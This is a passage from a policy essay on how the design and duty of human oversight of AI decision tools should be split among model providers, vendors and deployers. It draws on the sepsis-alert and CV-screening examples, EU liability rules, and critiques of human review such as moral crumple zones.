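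A vendor that tells the hospital to choose a threshold, train its staff and watch for errors is relying mostly on the third kind of measure. Under the standard's logic, it should do this only for risks it cannot reasonably reduce through the product. Epic departed from this order in its first reply to the Michigan study, when it pointed to the hospital's tuning although the model itself ranked patients poorly. It followed the order more closely with the second model, changing the design and building in a way to tune it.

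Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic notes, so their makers may not have to follow ISO 14971. Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets an order similar to that standard's for managing the risks of high-risk systems, though Article 14 does not rank built-in oversight above measures left to the deployer.

The order also can't produce a threshold that suits every hospital. But a vendor could build the local test into the product. Before the alerts went live, the software could run the model on the hospital's past patients and show, for each threshold, how many cases it would have missed and how many alerts each ward would have received per shift. The hospital would still choose the threshold. If it had too few cases of its own, the vendor could supply pooled results from similar hospitals.

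Requiring this test would delay some launches, and a hurried manager could click through it, but it would address an error that bedside staff can't correct on their own. A nurse can examine the patient and dismiss a false alarm, but gets no alert when the score stays below the threshold, as happened with 1,709 of the sepsis cases in the Michigan study.

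## The arguments for each way of dividing the work

People on each side usually accept that the model provider knows more about the model's failures and the deployer knows more about the setting, but they disagree about which kind of knowledge should decide who designs oversight. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties among the companies behind an AI system.

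| Principle | The duty goes to whoever | In CV screening |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Shapes how the system works or how people use it | Model provider for training, vendor for the screen, employer for staffing |
| Foreseeability | Can reasonably anticipate the harm | Model provider for general biases, employer for their effect on its own applicants |
| Benefit | Gains from the system | All three |
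| Capability | Has the expertise, resources and access to prevent the harm | Model provider for flaws in the model, employer for tests on local data |

Teichmann argues that the principles work together, so that no company gets tasks it can't carry out. This is too optimistic, because the principles can point to different companies. If a language model favours CVs it wrote itself, foreseeability and capability point to the model provider, which can test for the bias, while control over the review queue points to the vendor. Benefit points to all three companies but doesn't settle how much each should do. In unclear cases, Teichmann would ask who controls the relevant part of the model and can fix it. That works for the bias itself, but not for a review queue when one company knows about the bias and another controls the queue.

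He assigns human oversight to the deployer, because a model's creator can't ensure that anyone is watching when the system runs. This is a good reason for the deployer to carry out the oversight, but a weaker one for the deployer to design it. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the application builder identifies the oversight measures even when the deployer carries them out.

### The provider can build once for everyone

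The main economic argument for giving the work to the provider comes from accident law. The "least-cost avoider" is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. If the law makes that party pay for the harm, the party has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose a provider can build a check for $300,000, and 400 deployers could each build their own for $10,000. If all the deployers did, they would spend $4 million in total. Probably only some would, so the table assumes one in five. It also shows the results if the provider's check suits only 70% of settings.

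| Who builds the check | Deployers with a suitable check | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 deployers | 400 | $4,000,000 |
| One deployer in five | 80 | $800,000 |
| Provider, and the check suits everyone | 400 | $300,000 |
| Provider, and the check suits 70% | 280 | $300,000 |
| The same, plus one in five of the other 120 deployers | 304 | $540,000 |
| The same, plus all of the other 120 deployers | 400 | $1,500,000 |

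The poor fit raises the cost of covering all 400 deployers from $300,000 to $1.5 million, which is still far less than $4 million. The provider's check would be worth building if it suited as few as 31 deployers that would otherwise have built their own.

The answer can change if the common check is compulsory. Compared with 400 separate checks, the mixed arrangement saves $2.5 million, or about $21,000 for each of the 120 deployers that the common check doesn't suit. If the check wastes an hour of staff time a day at each of these deployers, at $40 an hour and 250 working days a year, it costs each one $10,000 a year, which cancels the saving in a little over two years. Letting deployers turn the check off would solve this, but some of the 280 it suits would probably turn it off too.

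*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders, meaning those who can prevent harm most cheaply. It adds that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous or as developers know more than operators do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports "a growing consensus" on this among scholars, with a range of caveats, but does not argue for it. Both works are mainly about who should pay for very large losses from advanced AI. Bias in a CV screener depends much more on local facts, so the consensus is weaker support for having the provider design a recruiter's screen.

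A provider that can build a check cheaply may still have too little reason to do so. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells one language model to several competing firms. The provider spends money on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm decides how much safety work to add. Because the provider has already spent its money when the negotiations start, it recovers only part of what its work is worth to the firms, and so may spend less than would be best for the industry.

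The same could happen with the invented check. Suppose the deployers that wouldn't build a check wouldn't pay for one either. The common check would then save $10,000 each for one in five of the 280 suitable deployers, or $560,000 in all. If the provider collected half of this through higher fees, it would receive $280,000 and lose $20,000 on the project. The benefit to job applicants isn't counted, because they aren't the provider's customers.

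Tsoy also finds that, in his model, the provider invests more in extra safety training when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because a usage fee discourages firms from using the AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether pricing also affects the oversight tools that providers supply.

### Would provider duties burden open models?

A provider has little control over how others use a model once they have downloaded it. Htin warns in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, could "strangle open-source development". *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would place liability first on the deployer that adapts an open model for a specific purpose.

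These objections are convincing against a duty to supervise how others use an open model, but much less so against a duty to test the model and publish its known failures, because the provider can do both before release. A volunteer project may not be able to afford much testing, which is a reason to adjust the duty to the provider's resources. A large company that gives its model away as part of its business can afford it.

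### The deployer controls the setting

The best argument for the deployer is that a provider can do little from a distance. It can't give a recruiter more time, and it doesn't know that this week's vacancy is unusual. The four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds. Teichmann adds that if providers had all the duties, deployers might use AI recklessly on the grounds that the provider had certified it.

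Htin would hold a deployer negligent if it assigned a person to oversee AI without designing the work around what people can do. For example, a court could require judges to enter their own reasoning before they see a risk score, and a hospital could train staff on cases where its software gives wrong answers. Htin also wants deployers to use systems that show when the model is working outside the range of its training data. A deployer can train its own staff, but this warning has to come from the product or the model, so most deployers could meet this duty only by buying from a supplier that provides it.

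Deployers may also fail to use the control they have over the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring providers to specify oversight measures but not requiring deployers to implement them. Their reading is debatable, since Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions that describe those measures. If they are right, an employer could receive a well-designed oversight procedure and legally ignore much of it.

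These duties would also fall on many organisations that are poorly equipped for them. A $10,000 check costs $1 per applicant for an employer with 10,000 applicants, but $200 per applicant for an employer with 50. Exempting small employers would be hard to justify to their applicants, who lose just as much from a wrongful rejection. It would be fairer to ask small deployers for what any employer can provide, such as a named recruiter with enough time and authority, and reports of the errors that recruiters notice. The vendor could then supply the screen and the test cases.

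### One accountable party for each task

CoSAI's rule that every activity should have exactly one accountable party makes it harder for companies to blame one another. Shavit and colleagues, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), propose a related principle that "at least one human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an AI agent causes. Their principle is easier to defend than CoSAI's because it guarantees that a victim has somebody to approach without forcing a court to ignore everyone else who contributed to the harm.

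The stricter rule suits small tasks with visible results, such as publishing test results or training recruiters, but it suits larger goals less well. For example, whether recruiters catch most errors depends on both the vendor's screen and the employer's staffing. If only the employer is accountable, the vendor has little reason to improve the screen. CoSAI's rule can still help if it assigns one company to measure the share of errors recruiters catch and report it to the other.

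The single accountable party can also be the wrong one, especially if it is a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading that operators used instead misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room and that managers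 had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which it did not recover, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had started to replace these sensors on that model but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. The pilots had spent most of the flight monitoring a system that rarely needed intervention, and then had to take over when it failed. People who review AI output are in a similar position when nearly all of it is correct.

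Elish's most recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and its built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Htin reports that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family and that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television show, but she had not designed the car or her job.

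Elish chose these famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. In a counterexample she gives, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer was blamed, partly because months of investigation came before the publicity. Her article is about public perceptions of blame and doesn't address legal liability.

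The idea is still a useful test of any division of work. A recruiter who has a "reject" button but no warning about the model's bias is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. The vendor and the employer would both benefit if the recruiter took the blame, so neither is well placed to judge alone whether the recruiter had a fair chance of noticing the error.

### A joint duty, with reports flowing back

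*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight requires designing its human, technological and organisational parts together. In its example, an operator monitors single outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases, and developers study the system's behaviour over time. Htin would make the provider and deployer share a duty to monitor the system after launch. Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and providers would have to fix known problems. Htin compares these fixes to a car recall, except that a software update costs far less. Punzi and colleagues include a smaller version of this shared duty in their checklist, where they ask whether the builder and the deployer have a way to keep refining oversight as new risks emerge.

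Deployers' reports to the provider are most valuable for rare failures. If software misreads one CV in 2,000, an employer with 1,000 applicants a year will see the error about once every two years and probably dismiss it as an oddity. Across 400 such employers, it will happen about 200 times a year. Even if employers noticed and reported only one case in ten, the provider would have 20 examples a year to study.

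A weakness of a joint duty is that each party may leave the work to the other. Economic models differ on how serious this is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a model provider and a "domain specialist", roughly an application builder. The provider makes the model safer up to some level, and the specialist can then make it safer still. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

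To illustrate the effect, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The figures below are invented, but they follow the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, with the revenue shares held fixed.

| Rule | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
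|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Provider must reach 1.2, finished product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With no rule, each company adds safety until any further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. A weak rule on the finished product makes things worse, because the provider can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach the required level of 1.6. The specialist accepts this because a small profit is better than none. Rules on both companies raise safety and leave both better off, since each can rely on the other to do its part.

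This backfiring doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, where a minimum standard on either side never reduces investment in safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or stop firms from using its AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues represent costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model has been checked against data on real companies, so together they support only the modest conclusion that a weak rule on deployers or application builders alone is risky and a rule on both sides is safer.

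### How liability changes incentives

Negligence law could enforce a joint duty without a new regulator. US courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care with the Learned Hand formula, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an employer has a 5% chance each year of losing $400,000 because its screening software discriminates. The expected loss is $20,000, so a $10,000 check looks like a reasonable precaution.

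But this assumes that the check prevents the whole loss. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the check prevents about $12,000 in losses, which is still more than the $10,000 it costs. If they catch 10%, it prevents only $2,000. A court that applied the formula carefully would have to ask how well the reviewers perform, and an employer couldn't answer without having tested them.

Htin would apply negligence law to suppliers too. When AI causes a harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. This would help victims who can't inspect the model. It would also give companies a predictable defence, though perhaps one that is too easy to establish, since a company can follow a standard even if its reviewers miss errors.

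The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they were careful. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice on the directive, says that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

Several of its rules give suppliers less reason to rely on a human reviewer to limit their liability. Suppose defective hospital software contributes to a patient's injury, and a nurse also overlooks a warning sign. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient, though the vendor may be able to recover money from others under national law. The vendor also can't limit its liability to the patient by contract. And if the software doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent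 that kind of injury, the court must presume that it is defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 14 might count as such a requirement.

A language model inside the product would probably be a "component". If a defect in the model makes the product defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either the model provider or the vendor. The model provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the vendor's instructions. It therefore has a good reason to document the information it gave the vendor, and the vendor has a good reason to ask for that information.

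The directive does much less for a rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a lost job or a refused loan. It also generally doesn't apply to a deployer that only uses the product, though a company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an open-source model into a commercial product is still liable for the product, which answers much of the concern about volunteer projects.

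Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that it has no successor. Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, companies will therefore settle by contract, "if at all", whether the human fallback is real, and job applicants and patients have no part in those negotiations.

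A Colorado law fits hiring better. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that the 2026 law assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of fault when automated decision-making leads to a discrimination claim. If a vendor hid a known bias and the employer gave recruiters 14 seconds per application, a court could find both at fault. This seems fairer than choosing one of them in advance, but it makes the outcome harder to predict, and each company will probably spend money on documents that blame the other.

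### What if human oversight doesn't work?

All of these arguments assume that somebody can design oversight that works, which Green (2021) doubts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can comply by having someone approve every result without thought. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, which often fails because people are bad at telling which recommendations to reject. The other seven were stricter and required "meaningful" human input, but none defined "meaningful".

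Green cites London police officers who judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were, and American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants in ways that increased racial disparities. Explanations of the AI's advice don't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong advice more. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* gives a more recent example, a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

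Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the decision to use it the more important mistake.

He proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

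1. The agency justifies its use of the algorithm in writing. It has to show that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the decision, and that people can oversee it. This last point requires experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the system.
2. The public or a democratically accountable body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which needs the city council's consent.

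Green would make the deployer prove its case before it starts using the system, whereas most of the rules in the AI Act and in usage policies assume that human review is valuable. The proposal is harder to apply to a private employer, which has no council to approve its software. Experiments would also be expensive for a small firm. A vendor could run them once with recruiters from many employers and publish the results. Each employer could then repeat a small part with its own staff.

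His evidence for the first criticism is strong but doesn't show that oversight must fail. Green calls it an open empirical question whether better design could improve oversight. He mentions that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice can help, and that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Danish recruiters who combined AI suggestions with their own searches also produced fairer lists. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, agrees that studies have consistently found no improvement in performance, but criticises researchers for generalising from highly stylised experiments and for treating every kind of oversight as the same, even though a judge who makes the final decision has a very different job from an operator who can stop a machine.

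Wilson, Swana and colleagues share most of Green's doubts. In *Humanwashing* (2026), they cite a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues that suggests when human review is worth having. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. Adding a person reduced performance when the AI outperformed people, but when people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

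Reviewers are therefore most likely to help with the kinds of case they handle better than the software does. To find those cases, an employer would need to learn from the model provider where the model fails and measure how well its own recruiters do on the same cases. If it finds none, human review will probably not make the decisions more accurate, and the employer will have to choose between improving the software and not using it.
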